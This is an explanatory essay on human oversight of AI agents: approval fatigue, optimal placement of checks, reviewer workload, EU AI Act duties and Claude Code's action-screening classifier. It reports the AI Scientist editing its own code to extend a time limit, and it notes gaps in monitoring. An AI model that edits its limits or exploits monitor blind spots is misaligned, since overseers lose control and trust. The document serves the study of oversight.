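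Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue within Chrome. People clicked through 82% of the most common type of identity warning, and they clicked through half of these warnings within about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates, and took 2.7 seconds to click through half. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but the two types of warning also differ in meaning. An expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked properly before. Unlike the planted commands, browser data also can't show which of these decisions were mistakes.

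Letting people save their answers reduces the number of repeated questions, but in Claude Code it can also allow commands the user has never seen. Important prompts could also be made to look different. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to routine notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary approval prompt. To make such a prompt stand out, the software would first have to detect that the command was dangerous.

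## Calculating when a person should check

Approving every command wears people out, but if they review the work only at the end, the agent may already have built an hour of work on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate after which steps the software should pause the agent for a check so that the user gets a correct result in the least time.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

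Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks, including filling a shopping cart, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking in the video game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task. In the other four they checked only at the end, and thought aloud as they looked for errors. The agents made many errors. They reported adding groceries that weren't in the cart, chose the wrong hotel dates and copied the wrong amounts from invoices.

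People mostly dealt with errors in the same way. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent what had gone wrong, and it redid that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent lets users take control at any time, but six said this left them unsure when to look. Checking every step was no better, and one person would rather have done the task by hand.

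### The expected time of a schedule

The model measures everything in the user's time. Suppose she has confirmed that the work is right up to step i, and her next check comes after step j. The calculation needs five quantities:

- C is the time she takes to confirm whether the work is right at step j.
- D is the time she takes to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- K is the time she takes to explain a correction.
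- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step.
- pₖ is the probability that step k succeeds if all the steps before it were right.

Zhou and colleagues let the times differ from step to step. If they are the same for every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ F(m) · [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if the user places her later checks optimally. It equals the smallest value of T(j, k) over all possible next checks k, and is zero after the last step.

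The probability that every step since the last check is right is P = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ. If every step is right, the reviewer spends C on the check and moves on.

F(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, which is pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ). In that case, she inspects m − i steps to find the error and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The last step she knows to be right is now m − 1, so V(m − 1) gives the remaining time. The corrected step can fail again with the same probability as before.

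The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. K doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it. Postponing a check therefore saves C but increases the expected time for diagnosis and rework.

Dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by reusing the answers to shorter ones, finds the best schedule by working backwards. If only the last step remains, the next check has to come after it. If two steps remain, the program compares a check after the first with a check after the second, reusing the expected time it has already calculated for the last step. It continues like this to the start. An error at step i + 1 sends the user back to step i, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation and the program has to solve for it. A 16-step task has 32,768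 possible schedules, but the program needs to compare only 136 pairs of a starting point and a next check.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 70% chance of success. Every time is one unit, and correction time is left out. If the user already knows that step 1 is right, she checks after step 2. This takes one unit, and 30% of the time she also needs one unit for diagnosis and one for rework, and is then back where she was:

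V(1) = 1 + 0.3 × (2 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.6 ÷ 0.7 = 2.29

From the start, a single check at the end can have three outcomes. E stands for the expected time of this schedule.

| Outcome | Probability | Diagnosis | Rework | Time still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | E |
| Only step 2 wrong | 0.21 | 2 | 1 | 2.29 |

E = 1 + 0.3 × (3 + E) + 0.21 × (3 + 2.29), so E = 4.30

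If she checks after each step instead, the expected time S is:

S = 1 + 0.7 × 2.29 + 0.3 × (2 + S), so S = 4.57

Checking only at the end is quicker. If each step has only a 50% chance of success, checking twice is quicker, taking 8.0 units instead of 8.5. The two schedules take equally long at a success rate of about 62%. In both examples the better schedule takes only about 6% less time, so a small mistake in placing the checks wouldn't matter much.

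The result also assumes that checking two steps together takes no longer than checking one. At 70% success, if the combined check took 1.2 units instead of 1, checking each step separately would be quicker.

### Five steps

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. All the times are again one unit. Working backwards with the formula gives these results:

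| Work known to be right up to | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Start | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The user should check after step 2 and again at the end, which takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 9.68 for checking only at the end and 8.96 for checking every step. The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and it catches their errors before the agent builds three more steps on them. The row for step 1 matters only if the user finds that step 2 was wrong and has to go back.

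The paper gives a different schedule for this example, with checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. By its own formula, the extra check after step 3 adds about half a unit. This may be only a mistake in the example. If the experiment's software had the same fault, its schedules were slightly slower than they could have been, but the comparison with a single check at the end is still valid.

### Forty-eight people and planted errors

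To test the model, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent with fixed step times and planted errors. In one error, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. The 48 participants came from a university community. Each did every task once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end, plus one run without an error. The researchers estimated the success rates from earlier agent runs, and the times for checking and diagnosis from a pilot study with ten people.

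| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Agent's time per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.6% |

Overall, the average time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, intermediate checks made the run 4.5% longer. (The overall averages fit the task averages only if Overcooked contributed about 22 pairs of runs instead of 48, so its result is probably less certain than the others.)

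All the runs in this comparison contained an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those. But under the model, first errors tend to come early, where checks save the most, while the experiment included early, middle and late errors. It is unclear which difference matters more.

Most participants (39, or 81%) preferred intermediate checks, while seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) also disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. They had good reason to value the checks, because six of the seven runs they had just done contained errors. The same interruptions might annoy them with an agent that seldom fails. Some already wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, although agents often failed at shopping.

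The experiment didn't include checks after every step or at regular intervals, so it supports having some checks along the way but not the model's exact placement of them. Zhou and colleagues used simulation to compare the model's schedule with schedules that placed checks at random, varying the average number of checks and running each schedule 5,000 times. Schedules with very few or very many checks were slow, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting the number of checks about right.

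### Less waiting, more checking

In the experiment, the agent's execution took 78% of the time, confirming took 13% and diagnosis took 9%. With intermediate checks, execution time apparently fell by 22% and diagnosis time by 17%, but people spent longer confirming. These figures imply that the average user waited almost 50 seconds less but spent roughly 12 seconds more on checking. The checks saved time overall because the model weights a second of waiting the same as a second of attention.

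That makes sense for someone who watches the agent work, but most of the people who tested Magentic-UI wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. They would lose little from rework and a lot from being called back, so the best schedule for them would have fewer checks. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking a person for clarification: the interruption itself, the time the agent spends waiting for an answer, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. Zhou and colleagues' model has no term for an agent that sits idle until its user returns.

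The agent doesn't always have to be idle, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and in some cases to keep searching until the person is free.

Participants may not have experienced most of the waiting. Seven runs at the average time would take almost half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The software presumably shortened the waits, and the researchers counted the full assumed execution time.

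### Checks that miss errors

In the model, a check always reveals whether the work is right, and diagnosis always finds the first error. The people who reviewed web agents and code did much worse. The experiment measured time and preferences, so it provides little evidence about missed errors.

In the two-step task, suppose each step has a 70% chance of success and the reviewer misses half of all errors at any check. She never flags correct work, and once she knows something is wrong, she goes back to the start and finds the error.

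| | One check at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer: expected time | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| Perfect reviewer: wrong final results | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer who misses half: expected time | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Reviewer who misses half: wrong final results | 32% | 26% |

The careless reviewer finishes sooner because errors she misses need no rework. Minimising time is therefore no longer a sensible goal unless each wrong result adds a time penalty. In this example, the extra check takes 1.28 units and makes a wrong result about 6.6 percentage points less likely, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than about 20 units.

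Checking the same step more than once can help. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive how many errors remain when the agent repeats each step until the result passes a fixed number of checks. Suppose 5% of attempts are wrong, and each check misses half the errors and rejects 2% of correct work. Over 16 steps, the chance that at least one error remains is 56% without checks, 35% with one check per step and 20% with two.

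That calculation is valid only if the checks err independently. A person who looks twice at the same screenshot will probably miss the same thing both times. More checks also lead to more needless objections, a drawback that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes in its analysis of how long a review should be. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps has a 28% chance of objecting to at least one in a set of 16.

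### Reviewers who tire

A schedule can also make the reviewer worse at checking. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability is perfect for a certain number of reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Software chose which of a coding agent's 125 actions to send for review based on their estimated risk instead of timing.

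If the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending her everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%. If she could handle 50, sending everything let 39% through, while the best policy, which sent 72%, let 22% through. Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and aren't a finding about people. The percentages mean little because the set of actions was deliberately difficult and the curve is steep.

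*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate curve, in which a simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then declines. Software that accounted for this when handing image-classification cases to the expert was more accurate than software that assumed constant performance.

In Zhou and colleagues' model, fatigue would add a hidden drawback to each check, because it makes later checks less reliable. This is a reason to check less often and save attention for the steps where errors are likely or serious. The effect would be small in a single task with three checks, but larger for someone who supervises dozens of tasks a day.

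### Errors that don't spread, and unknown success rates

The model also assumes that once a step is wrong, every later step is wrong. That is true if the manager in Leeds has the wrong date, but not if a shopping agent forgets the olives, because the cheese in the cart is still right. In the simulated shopping task, marking a step as wrong made the agent redo every step after it. An agent that fetched only the missing item would have had much less to redo, so the 17.4% saving for shopping may be too high. Agents also sometimes notice and fix their own errors, which makes an early check less valuable.

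The designer also has to estimate the success rates. If a designer wrongly believed that each step in the five-step example was 99% reliable, the model would place a single check at the end. The task would then take 9.68 units instead of 7.51, or 29% longer. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the rates from real use, because agents may do better on benchmarks than in practice. Even then, an average can mislead, because error rates can differ between steps. Zhao and colleagues found that they varied sharply from one point to another in chains of calculations.

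*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests how strongly a wrong estimate of the error rate can affect checking, although the reviewer was an AI model. The model could look up figures to verify financial drafts. When 30% of the figures were wrong but it had been told 3% were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error.

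### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can redo a step only if it can undo the first attempt. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a page. Some can be reversed exactly, such as adding an item to a cart. For others, the agent can only compensate, for example by paying a cancellation fee. The rest are permanent, such as sending an email that somebody then reads.

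For the last two classes, a check after the action comes too late. Suppose the agent has taken five steps since the last check, each 98% reliable, and is about to buy a ticket. The chance that at least one step was wrong is about 10%. A one-minute check before the purchase is worthwhile if the money and trouble lost to a wrong ticket would be worse for the user than losing about ten minutes. The manager probably can't return her £96 ticket, so the check is clearly worthwhile for her.

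Even when reliability is high, such a check is still needed if the possible loss is large enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions and count costs other than time. *CASEL* (2026) simulates a similar system. It can test reversible changes in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and ask for human approval only for irreversible actions with serious estimated consequences. Irreversible actions of any kind make up 14% of all actions in the simulation.

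### More reliable agents

Zhou and colleagues quote success rates of around 30% on multi-step benchmarks, but those figures date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Newer models do much better. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems, each using the previous answer. When the model worked through a whole chain in one go, it got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, a success rate of about 99.4% per problem. Maths problems are tidier than tasks on websites, and even the best of the newer coding agents that Zeng and colleagues tested often reported faulty stages as complete. Still, 91% per step is probably an underestimate for many everyday tasks now.

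As reliability rises, the best schedule has fewer checks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the schedule had checks after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

Zhao and colleagues derive a simple rule for a slightly different case, in which a failed check makes the agent discard everything since the last successful one. If a check costs as much as c steps and each step fails with a small probability ε, the best interval is roughly √(c/ε) steps. Their exact formula gives these intervals:

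| Success per step | Best interval if a check costs as much as 1 step | Chance that such a check finds an error | Best interval if a check costs as much as 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 steps | 27% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 9 or 10 steps | 9% | 27 steps |
| 99.9% | 31 steps | 3% | 95 steps |

A test of the formula used GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic chains where about 5% of steps failed. A program served as a perfect checker. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the best of the tested intervals between checks were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted.

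The interval between checks grows with the square root of the average time between errors, so making errors a hundred times rarer lengthens it only about tenfold. If errors become ten times rarer and users respond by giving the agent tasks ten times as long, the number of checks per task roughly triples. Each check also covers more work and finds an error less often.

The rule depends on each check taking a fixed amount of time, however many steps it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time is instead proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step, because waiting saves no checking time. A person's check probably combines a fixed part, the time she needs to remember what the task was about, with the time she needs to read each step. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the average confirmation was 38% shorter with intermediate checks, since people had to consider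 only the latest steps.

### Reviews of a growing draft

In some work, the reviewer has to reread everything at each review. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that writes a document in stages without fully knowing what the user wants, with a fixed number of reviews. The agent's errors grow with the number of stages since the last review, and each review removes only some of them. If reviewing takes no time, the gaps between reviews should be almost equal. If each review takes longer because the draft has grown, the gaps should stay the same or widen as the work goes on. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation where later checks took longer.

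Luo and Ding tested this on ten-stage tasks with three reviews. Language models served as the agent, the reviewer and the judge. For 40 literature reviews, quality averaged 3.9 out of 10 without review and between 4.9 and 5.1 with every schedule they tried. Timing made almost no difference to quality, but reviewing after stages 7, 8 and 9 meant reading 60% more text than reviewing after stages 1, 4 and 9.

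Timing mattered more for ten web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the best average (7.7), and reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 were close behind (7.6). Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 averaged only 7.0, although the gaps between them also widen, and three reviews at the very start averaged 6.2. With so few pages, the order of the best schedules could easily change in a larger sample.

Reviews placed close together may also add little. *RippleCP* (2026) found this for a different kind of checkpoint, a saved state from which a coding agent can resume after a failure. The first checkpoint saved 100 seconds per task, while adding another checkpoint one step later made the task about a second longer.

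## Review as daily work: workload, fatigue and legal duty

At work, people often supervise several agents at once on top of their other duties, and nobody plants errors to see whether they notice. Evidence about daily review therefore comes mostly from logs and surveys, which record what people do and how tired they feel, but seldom how many errors they miss.

### What developers keep of an agent's code

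*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record, covering almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The developers volunteered to install a tool that publishes their sessions and records who wrote each line they saved to the project's history. They are probably early adopters, but they were doing their own work, and the Stanford researchers who collected the sessions don't sell agents.

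Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers left out about 30%, and the agents overwrote most of the remaining 10% or so. Developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

These developers sound much more critical than the Claude Code users who approved 97% of permission prompts, but the same person could easily approve nearly every prompt and still object to the agent's work. A developer can object because the program crashes, without having read any of the code. A commit doesn't show that anybody read the code either, and SWE-chat doesn't measure how long code waits for a second person to review it.

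In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but they kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 when developer and agent both contributed, and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. The tasks may have differed, though. Given the overall rate of 0.13, vibe-coded commits also made up at most about 6% of the scanned lines, so a few bad commits could have raised their rate. The share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

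### Agents waiting for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company using logs, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. They found that by August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in showing that they do a lot of work, and outsiders can't check the figures because the company didn't publish the raw data.

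Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Short pauses, rather than a long queue, could produce this figure. In SWE-chat, a typical Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, so someone who takes 80 seconds to read the result and type the next request leaves the agent waiting 80% of the time. The figure doesn't show that the waiting does any harm. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

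The amount of text is a clearer problem. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

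Reading everything would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Nobody needs to read everything, though. In the web agent traces that Zhang and colleagues labelled, about a quarter of the steps were enough to verify the answer. If the same proportion holds for engineers' work, the relevant text would still take 106 hours to read, so they would have to leave most of it unread.

The agents don't help reviewers much in deciding what to read first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding.

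Employees have responded with what the company calls meta-work, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. This is a share of sessions, not of working time. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that a classifier read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. It counted a chat as meta-work if the employee was writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing other agents' work, building tools to monitor agents, or documenting how to work with them. Building a monitoring dashboard therefore counts, but an hour spent checking code in an ordinary session does not. The rise suggests that organising agents has become a job in itself, but it doesn't measure how much time people spend on review.

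### Surveys of tired workers

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. The survey came from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on how to adopt AI and so benefits if they think they are doing it badly. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

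The question combines using AI with overseeing it, and people had to judge for themselves what caused their tiredness. The answers by occupation also don't clearly show that agents are the cause. ITPro reports figures of 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, although developers were among the earliest heavy users of agents.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are modest and may partly reflect the job, since people with demanding jobs may be more tired anyway and have more output to check. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study by Berkeley researchers at a 200-person US technology firm, where AI tools added to employees' workload and led to more burnout. Because it followed one firm over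 time, this study is better evidence that the tools caused the strain, but it concerns AI use in general rather than review specifically.

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) announced a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They reported spending 6.4 hours a week, or 37% of their time with AI, on "botsitting", which includes giving the AI background information, supervising and correcting its output, and switching between tools. Checking therefore takes up only part of the 6.4 hours. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question, and few people could accurately estimate from memory the time they spend on such a mixture of activities.

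Glean concludes that AI tools lack access to company information, which it sells software to provide. In its survey, half the workers whose tools lacked context felt worn out by AI, compared with 18% of the others. But workers who are fed up with a tool may be more likely to complain that it lacks information.

Of the surveyed workers who used AI, 69% admitted to passing on AI work that they hadn't verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently stand behind. This is the survey's most believable result, because workers had little reason to exaggerate it. It means that the 6.4 hours exclude a good deal of checking that workers skipped.

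### Whether delegation still saves time

Delegating work to AI can save time even when the work needs heavy review. Glean's workers estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. If that is the saving before botsitting, as the announcement implies, their net saving was still about 4.6 hours.

Whether an agent saves time depends a lot on the size of the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job takes a person four hours by hand, while describing it to an agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing the result takes 40. If one result in four is useless and she has to do the whole job herself, the average time is 50 + 0.25 × 240 = 110 minutes, less than half the time by hand. For an eight-minute job that takes one minute to describe and six and a half to check, the same failure rate gives an average of nine and a half minutes, so she would do better without the agent. Checking took about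 six and a half minutes in the study of the three trace summaries.

Anthropic's records are better evidence than workers' estimates, because time an engineer spends on review leaves less time for producing code. The Korean summary describes a comparison of 192 engineers who started using agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters went on to produce considerably more code, so their review evidently didn't use up all the time they saved. The company also compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person committed in the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds at similar rates.

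Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code isn't necessarily better code and that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. Code with a silent defect also counts as good in deletion rates until somebody finds the defect. If engineers saved time partly by checking less, some of the work will come later, perhaps for someone else.

SWE-chat suggests that delegating all the coding to an agent may not be the fastest approach. Sessions in which the developer and agent both wrote code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 10.7 for vibe coding. But these times exclude work that developers did before and after the session, and those who shared the coding may have spent more time on that work.

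### Losing the skill to review

Delegating work to agents saves time now but could also make people worse at reviewing it later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents. They argue that a good reviewer needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and question its claims. People keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does, so the longer they delegate, the less able they are to notice that something has gone wrong.

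The paper cites several kinds of evidence. People who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Developers told interviewers that they felt distant from the code they had to review and had trouble fixing even simple problems. People have mistaken fluent writing or citations for accuracy. Even experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

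Most of this shows that people think less while an AI is helping them, not that they lose the ability to think without it. An essay writer's brain may have less to do because the software is writing the essay. To show lasting loss, researchers would have to follow agent reviewers for months and test whether they catch fewer errors than before. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more silent defects in the second round, after they had seen their earlier results. Reviewing can therefore build skill, at least over an hour or so and with feedback.

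The argument is stronger for beginners, who have no existing skill to rely on. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers, whose judgement companies still need. The juniors who remain may also learn less from their colleagues. In an earlier Anthropic study, one employee said junior people asked questions less often.

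Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim, and the company treats the approval as a sign of success, training will favour such summaries. Reviewers will then find it even easier to approve plans without thinking. This is plausible because people are known to prefer agreeable models, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't measure it in any agent.

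Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long run. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not impossible. They also argue that better displays won't solve the problem, because explanations still depend on a reader who is alert and knows the subject. The experiments with web agents support this second argument, since a better display made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

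A third objection is that agents will become so reliable that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that regulations require oversight now. Regulations do require it, but that doesn't show that the oversight does any good.

### Breaks, practice and planted errors

The paper proposes remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. Builders could group related actions so that the reviewer checks a finished piece of work instead of many fragments. They could also have her record her own answer before she sees the agent's, or ask her what evidence would change her mind. Ghosh and Sarkar's experiment with faulty plans couldn't establish that such questions help. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

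Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Breaks probably have the best evidence, at least for live monitoring, since a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in performance in Mackworth's clock test. Employers could also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and assign reviews to people who don't benefit from the approval.

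Another proposal is to use software to detect when a reviewer spends less time on each review while her approval rate stays the same. But a reviewer who is learning also gets faster, and one who knows she is being timed can leave the window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues recognise both this gaming and the risk that employers will use the data for surveillance.

Planted errors, also called canaries, measure the miss rate directly. An employer adds known mistakes to an agent's work, counts how many the reviewer catches and removes the rest before they cause harm. Estimating one reviewer's miss rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she misses five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. Narrowing it to ten points either way would take almost a hundred, so the method is more practical for a whole team. Planting errors also makes them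 less rare, which might reduce the low-prevalence effect, but each one takes time away from reviewing real work.

### Responsibility without control

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, concentrate on who takes the blame. They argue that companies present the user as the safeguard but don't give her what she needs to act as one. She then absorbs the blame for failures that she couldn't have prevented. (Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interviews with 17 developers that it cites, so the three aren't independent.)

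Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight. The user has to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. Most products provide mainly for the last, with pause buttons and approval prompts, but a pause button is of little use if the user can't tell when to press it.

One of the paper's examples is the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Somebody who saw only the results would think the limit had worked. The paper's own fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test agents on routine research tasks and then review the outputs and logs. The team found results that an agent had reached through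 a shortcut or with misaligned data. These scientists know the subject and have set aside time to look, so most offices would probably find such errors less often.

Passi and Singh accept that an agent loses much of its value if the user has to review every action. They want builders to make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it and to restrict an agent before it starts. They also want employers to give reviewers time, training and authority, and to arrange independent reviews of failures. They don't estimate how much time this would take, so it is hard to judge how often delegating work to an agent would still be worthwhile.

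### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, so it wouldn't normally cover a travel agent like the one in Leeds or an ordinary coding agent. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

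The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

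These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Urging Mackworth's watchers to pay attention had no effect, and developers who had heard about security problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such rules set out what overseers must be able to do, with little regard for whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

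Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum miss rate. It requires measures in proportion to the risk, so each company has to work out its own staffing. Suppose an agent ranks 200 job applications a day, 2% of the rankings are wrong, and a careful check takes six minutes and catches half the errors. Checking every application takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time reviewers, who catch two of the four daily errors. One person checking a random tenth needs only two hours a day but catches about one error a week.

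She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If she thinks the agent is rejecting good candidates, she has to be able to stop it and delay the hiring, even if a manager with a post to fill objects. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly would be a poor choice of reviewer.

Both arrangements take ten hours of checking for each error caught. Random sampling reduces checking time only by catching fewer errors. To catch more errors in the same two hours, the reviewer would need some way to tell which 20 applications to open.

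## Screening every action with a classifier

Software could screen every application and flag the suspect ones for the recruiter to open. Claude Code's auto mode screens a coding agent's actions in this way. It checks for dangerous actions, such as a command that deletes a database, but doesn't judge whether the agent's work is correct, so it wouldn't flag the wrong train date or the missing refund.

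### Rules first, then two stages

Most actions never reach the classifier. In its March 2026 account of the design, Anthropic describes fixed rules that allow any action that can't change the system, such as reading or searching files. The rules also allow edits to files in the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those later. The user's own narrow allow-rules still work, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command.

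Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. This was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The few actions it flags go to a slower second stage, where the same model gets the same material and is asked to reason before deciding.

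The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending private data outside the company or changing shared systems. They also list exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. After checking both lists, the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action.

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic chose this partly to keep the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision. This seems a sensible precaution, since a reasonable-looking process persuaded many reviewers of Magentic-UI's traces. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the classifier then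 blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The missing results sometimes matter. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

### What the second stage adds

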